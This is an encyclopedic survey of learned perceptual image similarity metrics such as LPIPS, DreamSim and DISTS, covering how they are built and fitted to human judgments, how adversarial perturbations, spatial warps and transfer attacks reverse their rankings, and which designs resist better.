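# Adversarially robust perceptual similarity metrics: E-LPIPS, R-LPIPS and their successors

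## What a learned perceptual distance measures

A perceptual distance, also called a perceptual metric, is a number meant to grow with how different two images look to people. To compute a learned perceptual distance, both images are passed through a neural network built for another task, usually recognizing objects, and the network's internal responses are compared instead of the pixels. The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from 2018, where a lower value means more similar images. Researchers use these distances to score image generators, train restoration software and look for copies of pictures. Someone can deliberately alter an image to make the distance badly wrong. Adversarially robust perceptual metrics, including early ones such as E-LPIPS (2019) and R-LPIPS (2023), are designed to prevent this.

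### Why pixels are a poor guide

The simplest way to compare two images is the Euclidean or ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a common measure in image compression, puts the same squared error on a logarithmic scale. Both treat each pixel as unrelated to its neighbors, so images that look the same can score as very different. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The ℓ2 distance is then as large as it can be, yet the picture looks the same. Photographs are smoother, but their edges and fine texture behave similarly.

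*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) measured how people and metrics respond to small image shifts. In the study, 30 people viewed pairs of 256×256 crops from photographs, with one crop displaced by zero to nine pixels, and judged whether the two were the same. They answered "same" in 93.3% of responses for identical pairs, 80.7% for a one-pixel shift and 56.0% for a two-pixel shift. The participants knew that the crops might be shifted, so they were probably more alert to shifts than ordinary viewers.

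Ghildyal and Liu then took image triplets, each with a reference and two distorted versions, shifted the distorted versions slightly, and counted how often a metric's ranking of the two reversed. On 64-pixel images, a one-pixel shift reversed the ℓ2 ranking in 12.3% of triplets, and a three-pixel shift in 28.8%. SSIM, a hand-designed formula from 2004 that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, did no better, at 13.1% and 32.7%.

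Pixel distances also understate some visible changes. Blurring a photograph makes it look very different but changes its pixel values relatively little, so the ℓ2 distance stays small.

### LPIPS, step by step

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on an observation from image synthesis researchers that the responses inside an image classifier are better for comparing images than pixels are. These responses are called features, and the network that computes them from an image is the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tried three convolutional classifiers (SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG). Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid with a list of numbers at each position, one per channel. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present at that position. AlexNet's five convolutional layers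 have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels.

To get the distance between images *a* and *b*, run both through the encoder and take one layer and one position at a time. Divide each image's list of channel values by its own length, so that both become vectors of length 1. This keeps the mix of patterns and discards their overall strength. Subtract one vector from the other, multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, square the results and add them. Then average over all positions in the layer and sum over the layers:

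$$d(a,b)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\big(w_{lc}\,(u_{lic}-v_{lic})\big)^2$$

Here *l* indexes the layers, *i* the positions in a layer's grid, and *c* the layer's channels. *N* is the number of positions in the layer, *u* and *v* are the unit-length feature vectors of *a* and *b*, and *w* is the channel's weight.

For example, suppose two images have features (3, 4) and (4, 3) at a position with two channels. Both vectors have length 5, so they normalize to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (−0.2, 0.2). With weights (1, 0.5) it becomes (−0.2, 0.1), and the squares add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The weight is applied before squaring, so halving it cuts that channel's contribution to a quarter.

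With both weights equal to 1, the result would be 0.08. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.96, and 0.08 = 2 × (1 − 0.96). So LPIPS without learned weights is, up to a constant factor, a cosine distance computed at each position.

LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than pixel distance does, but it remains somewhat sensitive to alignment because it still compares matching positions. In Ghildyal and Liu's test on 64-pixel images, the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed its ranking in 6.8% of triplets after a one-pixel shift and 9.7% after a three-pixel shift, well below the rates for pixel distance. On 256-pixel images, its advantage is slight at one pixel (2.8% against 3.6% for ℓ2) and grows with the shift, to 3.4% against 7.6% at two pixels and 3.8% against 10.8% at three.

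### Fitting the weights to human choices

The channel weights come from human judgments. People are bad at assigning consistent numbers to similarity, so researchers usually ask them for a comparison. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), a person sees a reference image and two others, and picks the one closer to the reference. Under a learned distance, the closer image is the one with the smaller distance to the reference.

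Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them two-alternative forced choices (2AFC), in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). The images are patches of 64×64 pixels, kept small to focus attention on low-level appearance rather than what the scene depicts. Some distortions are traditional, such as noise, blur, color shifts, warping and JPEG compression, applied alone or in sequence. Others come from 96 small neural networks that reconstruct damaged images imperfectly. The test data also include outputs of real software for super-resolution (enlarging an image with added detail), frame interpolation, video deblurring and colorization.

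Tuning changes only the channel weights and keeps the encoder frozen. Each training triplet yields two distances, one for each distorted patch, and a small extra network uses them to predict how people voted. Training adjusts this network and the weights together to reduce the prediction error. Each triplet has two votes, and the target is one half when the voters split. After every update, the procedure resets negative weights to zero, since a larger difference in a feature should never bring two patches closer. In the AlexNet version, about half of the 1,152 weights end at zero, including almost 80% of those in the first layer. A change that appears only in channels with zero weight does not affect the distance.

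Most of the gain over pixel distance comes from what the encoder learned while classifying photographs, and tuning the channel weights adds little. Averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, where guessing scores 50%, the ℓ2 distance agrees with people 63.2% of the time. AlexNet with random weights reaches 64.3%. AlexNet trained to classify photographs reaches 68.9% with equal channel weights and 69.8% with tuned ones. When Zhang and colleagues let training change the entire encoder as well, AlexNet's agreement rose from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion used in training but fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the outputs of real software.

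People score only 73.9% on this scale because they often disagree. Each test triplet has five votes, and a metric earns credit equal to the share of voters who chose the same patch. If four of five people prefer the first patch, a metric that also prefers it earns 0.8. A person drawn from the same crowd picks the first patch with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, so their expected credit is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In general, if a share *p* of the votes goes to one patch, the expected human score is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 only when everyone agrees. A metric that always chose the majority's patch would score higher than people do, so 73.9% is a reference level rather than an upper limit.

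The figure also averages over widely different human scores, 82.6% on the distortion sets and 69.5% on the outputs of real software. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the human ceiling on BAPPS as 83%, but that fits only the distortion sets. A metric scoring 70% may be close to human consistency or far from it, depending on which sets were averaged.

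2AFC lets people decide for themselves which aspect to compare. To check whether this was a problem, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, of just noticeable differences, in which they briefly showed people two patches, one after the other, and asked whether they were the same. Across the methods they compared, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.93, so the forced choices seem to reflect something more stable than a momentary preference.

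### One vector for the whole image

Small patches leave out much of what makes two photographs look alike, such as the pose of an animal or the layout of a room. Larger encoders offer a different route. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions to place matching pictures and texts close together, and DINO learned from images without any labels. Each of them can summarize an entire image in a single feature vector, its embedding. The usual distance between two images is then the cosine distance between their embeddings,

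$$D(x,y)=1-\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big),$$

where *f* is the encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, take the square root of this quantity. The root equals the ordinary straight-line distance between the two unit-length embeddings, divided by √2, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which the plain version does not. Rankings come out the same either way. In both forms two different images can have distance zero, if their embeddings point in the same direction.

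*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called NIGHTS to test such distances. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced 100,000 triplets, each from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. The three images therefore share a subject but differ in pose, viewpoint, color, number of objects or layout. People voted over ten rounds, and a triplet was kept only while all its votes agreed. This left 20,019 triplets with about seven unanimous votes each. A metric can therefore score near 100% on NIGHTS, but the score measures agreement with people only on the fifth of triplets that they found clear.

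DreamSim is the distance that Fu and colleagues tuned on these data. It joins the embeddings of three encoders (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP) into one long vector and takes the cosine distance. Tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a large network and leaves the original parameters alone; here the trainable part comes to about 0.67% of each encoder's size. The training loss for a triplet is

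$$\max\big(0,\;0.05-\bar y\,(d_0-d_1)\big),$$

where *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the distances from the reference to the two candidates, and ȳ is +1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. The loss vanishes once the image that people preferred is closer by at least 0.05. Before any tuning the three encoders together agreed with people on 90.8% of NIGHTS test triplets, and after it on 96.2%.

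A good score on one dataset is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) tested LPIPS and DreamSim on both in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*. The two metrics scored almost the same on BAPPS (68.4% and 68.3%), but on NIGHTS LPIPS scored 76.4% and DreamSim 96.2%. Fu and colleagues had earlier measured 70.7% for LPIPS on NIGHTS, presumably with different settings. The table compares the learned distances with the older formulas.

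| Distance | BAPPS, % agreement | NIGHTS, % agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (ℓ2 on BAPPS, PSNR on NIGHTS) | 63.2 | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet, tuned weights) | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 |
| People | 73.9 | unanimous by construction |

*BAPPS figures from Zhang and colleagues, except DreamSim's, from Wang and colleagues; NIGHTS figures from Fu and colleagues.*

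A distance that matched every NIGHTS vote would still measure only overall similarity. Wang and colleagues asked people which of three images was the odd one out in a given aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. LPIPS matched a randomly drawn person in 46.2% of cases and DreamSim in 50.5%, since each gives the same distance whichever aspect is being judged. The team also tuned a vision-language model on these judgments, with the aspect given as a text prompt, and it came within 2.8 percentage points of the agreement rate between two people.

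### Two conditions

Agreement on 2AFC triplets is a test of ranking. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, state more directly what a perceptual distance *d*(*a*, *b*) should do:

1. It should be large when people see a large difference between *a* and *b*.
2. It should be small when people see the two as similar.

The striped image breaks the second condition for pixel distances, and blur strains the first.

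A metric can do well on BAPPS or NIGHTS and still violate both conditions. The conditions cover every pair of images, including pairs constructed to violate them. The datasets contain distortions from ordinary software and variations from an image generator, and were not built by searching for the pairs on which a given metric does worst.

### What people use these distances for

A learned perceptual distance is most often used to score a restored or generated image against a reference, whereas FID compares two whole collections of images. *MS-GS* (2025), which reconstructs 3D scenes from a few photographs, adds DreamSim to the usual measures because its rendered views sit a few pixels off the true ones. PSNR and SSIM drop steeply under such an offset, while DreamSim barely changes and still responds to added blur. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026)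 tests whether two crops of an original texture are closer to each other than a crop is to a synthesized imitation, as they should be. Over 10,000 pairs, DreamSim satisfied this more consistently than LPIPS did.

*What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing illustrated stories, uses DreamSim to compare each generated picture with the real next page. Across 32 system configurations, the average DreamSim distance correlates at −0.98 with a CLIP similarity score. This correlation is weaker confirmation than its size suggests, because CLIP is one of DreamSim's three encoders, so an image that CLIP encodes wrongly could well shift both scores.

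The distances also serve as training losses. For example, a network that removes noise can be trained to reduce the distance between its output and the clean original. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes an earlier project on satellite images that used CLIP similarity both as the metric and as an auxiliary loss, after 11,524 human comparisons had shown PSNR and SSIM to be near chance. Kettunen and colleagues point out that training against a metric is already a potentially adversarial situation. The optimizer adjusts the network to lower the distance, so if the distance is small for some images that look wrong, training may produce such images without anyone intending it.

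A copy-search system computes the distance between an uploaded picture and each picture in a protected collection, and flags any match whose distance is below a threshold. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, name copyright enforcement and digital forensics as existing uses of similarity metrics, and Croce and colleagues add the filtering of training datasets. The adversary in copy search is a person who wants to get past the filter, and who therefore needs an image that looks unchanged but has a large distance to the original. Such an image deliberately violates the second condition.

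### Perturbations, budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimization, that makes a model's output wrong. A budget ε usually limits the size of the change δ. An ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value change by at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets each one change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

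ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are hard to compare at a glance, and how much an ℓ2 budget can change each value depends on image size. A 64×64 color patch has 12,288 values. An ℓ2 budget of 1.0 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps out of 255. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5.

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step for the ℓ∞ case as

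$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\big),$$

with the gradient taken at the current image. *L* is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* is the correct answer, α is the step size and *S* is the set of allowed changes. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. APGD is a version that sets its step sizes automatically.

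In an attack on a perceptual distance, *L* can be the distance itself or the error on a 2AFC triplet. Unlike an attack on a classifier, an attack that tries to increase the LPIPS distance between an image and its original has to start from a randomly perturbed copy, because the distance between an image and an exact copy is zero, its minimum, and the gradient there is also zero.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses parameters that make the average loss on given examples small. Mądry and colleagues ask for parameters that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each example:

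$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. This is slow because every update includes a complete attack, and the result depends on how good that attack is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on individual images, found similar final losses, and conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Their experiments used image classifiers on two small datasets, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that PGD does not find.

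## How small perturbations change the distance

A change of two or three gray levels in one pixel is too small to see and barely affects a neural network's output. An adversarial perturbation combines thousands of these changes, with the direction of each chosen so that their effects add up.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with a very simple model, a weighted sum of pixel values. If *w* holds the weights and an attacker adds η to the image *x*, the output becomes

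$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta.$$

If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the attacker maximizes *w*·η by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Every term is then positive, and they sum to ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of pixel values and *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with *n*, even though the limit on each value stays the same.

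A 64×64 color patch has 12,288 values. If ε and *m* are both 0.01, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, each value contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the sum, and together they contribute 1.23. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most contributions would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.011, or 111 times smaller. This is why random noise of the same size has so little effect. Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial images in training. On handwritten digits, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise misclassified at least 86% of adversarial images, compared with 18% for one trained on adversarial images.

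For small changes to an image, a perceptual distance behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient once and move each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient changes as the image changes, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

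When the same paper appeared, four years before LPIPS, researchers were already using distances between convolutional features to approximate perceptual distance. Goodfellow and colleagues called that resemblance "clearly flawed" if two images that look identical can belong to different classes in the network's representation.

### Starting from two identical images

Because the gradient is zero when the two images are identical, only the curvature of the distance matters at first. Kettunen and colleagues write this out for a small change *v*:

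$$d(x,x+v)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv,$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the distance. A one-dimensional version would be *d* = 50*v*². Its slope is 0 at *v* = 0, but it is already 1 at *v* = 0.01 and 2 at *v* = 0.02. A little random noise is enough to get off the flat spot, and the gradient grows from there. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, also start from a slightly noisy copy in their attacks on image classifiers, which use LPIPS to limit the change.

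The matrix *H* also describes how unevenly LPIPS responds to changes in different directions. Kettunen and colleagues estimated its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along its main directions, for ten photographs. The largest eigenvalue was on average about 4,540 times the mean, so a change in the most sensitive direction raises the distance thousands of times more than a random change of the same length does on average. Gradient steps find such directions quickly. Ghazanfari and colleagues used gradient-based attacks to push LPIPS above 0.5, which they take to mean a visible difference, for nearly all of the photographs they tried.

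### Reversing a clear human choice

Metrics are hard to compare by how far an attack moves them, because a 10% rise in one metric's distance does not mean the same as a 10% rise in another's. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) avoid this problem by counting reversed rankings. They took the BAPPS test triplets on which all five voters had chosen the same image, 12,227 out of 36,344, and reduced the images to 64×64 pixels. For each triplet, they attacked the distorted image that the metric placed closer to the reference, stopping once the metric placed it farther away than the other. Because the voters had agreed unanimously on the original images, a reversal caused by a barely visible change is almost certainly an error.

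The attack raises the loss

$$J=\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{prey}}}-1\right)^2,$$

where *s* is a distance to the reference, "prey" is the image under attack, and "other" is the one left alone. With *s*(other) = 0.30 and *s*(prey) = 0.20, the fraction is 0.6 and the loss is 0.16. As the attack pushes the prey away from the reference, the fraction falls. At a distance of 0.30 the images tie and the loss is 0.25, and at 0.35 the ranking has reversed and the loss is about 0.29. The attack has to raise the prey's distance by half, which is a lot for a change that people should not notice.

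The PGD attack takes up to 30 steps of 0.001 within a budget of 0.03. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the budget equals 0.03 / 2 × 255, or about 3.8 gray levels out of 255. A second attack changes only one pixel but may give it any color. It uses differential evolution, a search procedure that needs no gradients. The search keeps a pool of candidate positions and colors, combines them into new ones, and retains those that raise the distance most.

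Besides LPIPS and the older formulas, the comparison includes WaDIQaM-FR, a 2018 network that predicts image quality, and DISTS, a 2020 metric that compares features over the whole image rather than position by position. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of the 12,227 triplets that a metric ranks as people did. The two middle columns show the share of those correct rankings that each attack reversed. Robust accuracy is the share of all triplets that the metric still ranks correctly under PGD.

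| Metric | Clean accuracy, % | Reversed by PGD, % | Reversed by one pixel, % | Robust accuracy under PGD, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 | 60.5 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 | 37.5 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3 | 100 | 31 | 0.1 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 78 | 82 | 20.4 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8 | 88 | 66 | 10.5 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 | 72.4 |

*Figures from Ghildyal and Liu; the last column follows from their counts.*

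LPIPS with AlexNet performs much better than plain pixel distance on clean images but much worse under a PGD attack. DISTS is the exception among the learned metrics, since it nearly matches LPIPS on clean images and PGD flips the fewest of its rankings.

L2 holds up well because its value is proportional to the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared pixel difference. If no pixel value moves by more than 3.8 gray levels, the RMSE between the prey and the reference cannot rise by more than 3.8. If the prey starts 12 levels from the reference and the other image is 20 levels away, the attack can raise the prey's distance to at most 15.8, so the prey still ranks closer. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit. A small pixel change can produce a large change in its features, as the huge eigenvalue spread suggests.

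The PGD figures probably overstate the robustness of LPIPS. Thirty steps of 0.001 add up to exactly 0.03, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if the gradient's sign at that pixel never changes. When Ghildyal and Liu raised the step size to 0.00375 and kept the budget, the reversals rose to 88% for LPIPS with AlexNet and 94% with VGG, but by only one percentage point for SSIM and L2. At the same budget, the single step of FGSM reverses about as many L2 and SSIM rankings as PGD does, but only 50% of AlexNet LPIPS rankings, compared with 78% for PGD with the original step size. An attack on a network gains from recomputing the gradient at each step, whereas the gradients of L2 and SSIM change little during the attack.

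The one-pixel results should be read differently because that attack ignores the 3.8-level limit. Turning one pixel of a 64×64 patch from black to white gives an RMSE of 255 / 64, or about 4 gray levels, so L2's loss of 43% of its rankings is unsurprising. In a 256×256 image, the same change would give an RMSE of only about 1. The attack is still worrying for LPIPS because the attacker needs only the scores the network returns.

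Ghildyal and Liu also ran PGD on the image farther from the reference to try to bring it closer. This reversed 59.9% of the correct AlexNet LPIPS rankings. An attacker can therefore change a ranking by making the poor reconstruction score better, as well as by making the good one score worse.

### How much depends on the choice of images

Reversal rates depend heavily on the gap between the two distances before the attack. The gap averaged 0.169 when AlexNet LPIPS rankings matched human judgments and 0.024 when they did not. PGD reversed 99% of the rankings that did not match.

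Two further datasets show how much this can change the results. Ghildyal and Liu kept 1,381 PieAPP test triplets on which more than 85% of people preferred the same image. At 256×256 pixels, PGD reversed 6% of the correct rankings for L2, 37% for SSIM, 73% for AlexNet LPIPS and 4% for DISTS. They also used 5,220 triplets from CLIC, a competition for image compression methods, without filtering for agreement. At the same size, PGD reversed 99.5% of the correct rankings for L2, 100% for both SSIM and LPIPS, and 87% for DISTS.

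L2's apparent robustness disappears when the images being ranked are of similar quality. This matters because people usually use a metric to compare good methods, whose results differ only slightly. DISTS lost fewer rankings than LPIPS in all of these tests. Its losses on CLIC fell to 33% when the images were 768 pixels wide, so the order of the metrics seems more dependable than any single percentage.

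### Moving pixels instead of recoloring them

PGD and FGSM change pixel values directly. The spatial attack, stAdv, warps the image slightly and leaves its colors largely unchanged. It assigns every pixel a displacement, usually a fraction of a pixel, and fills each position with the value found at the displaced location. If that location falls between pixels, the attack interpolates. For example, if two neighboring pixels have values 100 and 140, sampling a quarter of the way from the first to the second gives 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110. A tiny displacement at an edge can therefore change a value by ten gray levels, far outside the PGD budget, while the same displacement in a uniform patch of sky changes nothing.

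The optimizer searches over displacements and minimizes two terms together:

$$50\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{adv}}}\right)^2+0.05\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sqrt{(u_p-u_q)^2+(v_p-v_q)^2}.$$

In the first term, *s*(adv) is the distance of the attacked image from the reference. With the distances used earlier, the squared fraction starts at 0.36 and reaches 0.25 at a tie. In the second term, (*u*, *v*) is the displacement at a pixel *p*, and *q* runs over its four neighbors. This term penalizes neighboring pixels that move differently, because this makes straight lines look bent. Shifting the entire image uniformly would add no penalty.

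The spatial attack reversed 4,658 of 11,303 correct rankings by AlexNet LPIPS (41%). This is about half of PGD's rate, and the spatial attack's average RMSE was larger (2.4 gray levels against 1.3). Ghildyal and Liu used the spatial attack mainly because they expected its adversarial images to change other metrics' rankings too.

### Attacks carried over to other metrics

A white-box attack uses the target metric's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image against one metric and tries it on another. This is the realistic case when a website keeps its similarity metric secret. To test transfer, Ghildyal and Liu started with the 4,658 successful spatial attacks on AlexNet LPIPS. They dropped those with an RMSE above 3 gray levels, removed others that looked doubtful on inspection, and kept 2,726. They tested three versions of each image on 18 other metrics: the spatial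 attack alone, ten steps of PGD alone, and the spatial attack followed by ten steps of PGD.

The table also includes two other learned metrics: PIM, which was trained on neighboring video frames without human judgments, and ST-LPIPS, the shift-tolerant version of LPIPS that Ghildyal and Liu built in 2022. The three middle columns give the percentage of correct rankings that were reversed.

| Metric | Correct before, % | Spatial | PGD | Both | Correct after both, % |
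|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 77 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 70 |
| SSIM | 77 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 64 |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 76 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 71 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 85 | 6 | 19 | 28 | 61 |
| DISTS | 89 | 6 | 13 | 21 | 70 |
| PIM-1 | 91 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 60 |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 91 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 83 |

*Figures from Ghildyal and Liu; the last column follows from their counts.*

Combining the attacks usually works better than using either one alone, and more PGD steps make the combination stronger. With 20 PGD steps after the spatial attack, the reversal rate reaches 43% for LPIPS with VGG, 33% for DISTS and 12% for L2. For E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over random transformations, the rate was 21% under the spatial attack and 21% under PGD.

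In Ghildyal and Liu's 2022 tests of small image shifts, PIM was the steadiest metric on small patches, with a one-pixel shift reversing only 1.6% of its rankings. Surprisingly, the spatial attack reversed 31%. A metric that copes with a uniform shift can evidently still be vulnerable to a deliberately uneven one.

Attacks transfer much less well in clear cases. On the PieAPP images, 635 PGD attacks that succeeded against LPIPS with AlexNet reversed 11% of the correct rankings made by LPIPS with VGG. They reversed 0.4% of those made by L2 and at most 7% of those made by any other metric.

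### Why the older metrics resist transfer

L2 and SSIM match human judgments less well than the learned metrics do, but fewer of their rankings flip under transferred attacks. This is partly because of the size limit described above. The perturbations have an average RMSE of about 1.3 to 2.2 gray levels, so they can change the L2 distance only by about that much, whatever their pattern.

The metric an attack was built against also matters. All of these images were built against LPIPS with AlexNet, and LPIPS with VGG applies the same formula to another photograph classifier. A pattern that disturbs one network's features is likely to disturb some of the other's, whereas SSIM has no learned features to disturb. *IAP* (2025), which describes an attack on image classifiers, found that transfer depended on how similar the two architectures were and on their relative sizes. But similar architecture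 cannot fully explain the results here, because ST-LPIPS also uses AlexNet and is among the hardest to fool.

The comparison is also less favorable to the old formulas than it looks, because each reversal rate counts only the triplets that a metric ranked correctly before the attack. After the spatial attack alone, DISTS still ranks 83% of all 2,726 triplets as people did, compared with 74% for L2. After the combined attack, both rank 70% that way. The older metrics are worth choosing only when fairly strong attacks are likely.

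A metric that resists transferred attacks may still be vulnerable to direct ones. The combined transfer attack changes only 7% of WaDIQaM-FR's rankings, but PGD changes nearly all of them when it uses the metric's own gradients. SSIM's formula is public, so an attacker who knows that a system uses it can attack the metric directly instead of transferring an attack from LPIPS.

These results date from 2023, and later attacks may well transfer better. *SEGA* (2025) combines several source models to attack no-reference quality models, which rate an image without comparing it with an original. Earlier attacks mostly had weak effects on models they were not built for, and the combined attack changed the scores considerably more. Combining sources could plausibly also raise transfer rates for similarity metrics, where Ghildyal and Liu used only one source. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova,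 2026) still describes neural metrics that compare an image with a reference as highly vulnerable. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DreamSim, which came too late for the 2023 comparison, also fails under direct attack.

### Two designs that resist better

ST-LPIPS and DISTS came from work on harmless distortions such as small shifts, and neither trains on adversarial images. They change how the network shrinks its feature maps. A convolutional network usually keeps only some positions from one layer to the next, so it can lose or keep a fine detail depending on exactly where it falls.

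Suppose a row of responses is 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps the first, third and fifth, which gives 0, 8, 0. If the image moves by one position, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and the network keeps 0, 0, 0, losing the detail. If the network first blurs the row, replacing each response with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's, it keeps 0, 4, 0 before the move and 0, 2, 2 after it. These two results are much closer, so the distance changes less.

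Ghildyal and Liu added blurring filters of this kind to LPIPS and changed other parts of the network, including its padding and stride. On 256-pixel images, a one-pixel shift reversed 0.7% of the new AlexNet version's rankings, compared with 2.8% of the original's. Agreement with human judgments was 70.4% for the new version and 68.6% for the original, but a plain LPIPS retrained in the same way scored 70.5%, so the gain comes from the retraining rather than the new design.

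DISTS uses ℓ2 pooling, which replaces each small neighborhood with the square root of a weighted average of its squared values, so it also blurs. It then compares statistics computed over the whole image. A texture that shifts slightly keeps nearly the same statistics, even though few of its positions still match. An attacker presumably has to disturb features across much of the image to change those statistics, which would help explain the low PGD rate. But changing one pixel reversed 67% of the correct DISTS rankings on small patches, so this explanation is incomplete.

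DISTS has resisted direct attacks better than ST-LPIPS. On the PieAPP images at 256 pixels, PGD reversed 48% of the correct ST-LPIPS rankings, compared with 73% for LPIPS and 4% for DISTS. When the same images were reduced to 64 pixels, ST-LPIPS was barely better than LPIPS (82% against 85%), and on CLIC at 256 pixels PGD reversed every correct ranking by both metrics. Blurring seems to remove much of the fine pattern produced by an attack on another network, but an attacker who has the gradients of ST-LPIPS can find a pattern that survives the blurring.

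### Can people see the changes?

Ghildyal and Liu call their perturbations imperceptible based on the small RMSE and their own inspection of the images. They did not show the attacked images to a panel of viewers. For AlexNet LPIPS, the average PGD attack has an RMSE of 1.3 gray levels and changes fewer than a third of the pixels by more than about 1.3 levels. Successful attacks on DISTS needed an average RMSE of 2.6 levels.

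A test by Laidlaw and colleagues gives some idea of what viewers would notice. They showed people a photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and asked whether the two were the same. When the attack could change each value by up to 2, 4 or 8 gray levels, people answered "different" for 7%, 11% and 39% of pairs. They did so for 8%, 17% and 37% of pairs at three strengths of the spatial attack, and for 4.1% of identical pairs.

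A budget of 3.8 levels is close to the middle of that range, so most viewers would probably miss the change, but a few would see it. The comparison is only approximate, because Laidlaw and colleagues built their attacks against classifiers using ordinary photographs, while the BAPPS patches are small and already distorted. Viewers who can flip between two images, or study them side by side for longer, would probably detect more.

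The rank test doesn't depend much on the perturbations being strictly invisible. All five voters preferred the same image, often when the other was plainly blurred or noisy. A faint grain that some people can spot is unlikely to change that preference, so the reversals are errors even if the perturbations are sometimes visible. In copy search, however, the altered picture has to look untouched.

Researchers often use LPIPS to judge whether an attack is visible. appliedAI, a German AI institute, argued in 2023 that perceptual metrics are unsuitable for this because adversarial images can manipulate their scores. Laidlaw and colleagues report more favorable evidence. Across seven kinds of attack, the average AlexNet LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. But two of their attacks use LPIPS to limit the change, and at the same limit of 0.5, people noticed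 a difference in 9% of the image pairs from one and 27% from the other. The same permitted distance can therefore correspond to quite different visibility when an attack is optimized against the metric.

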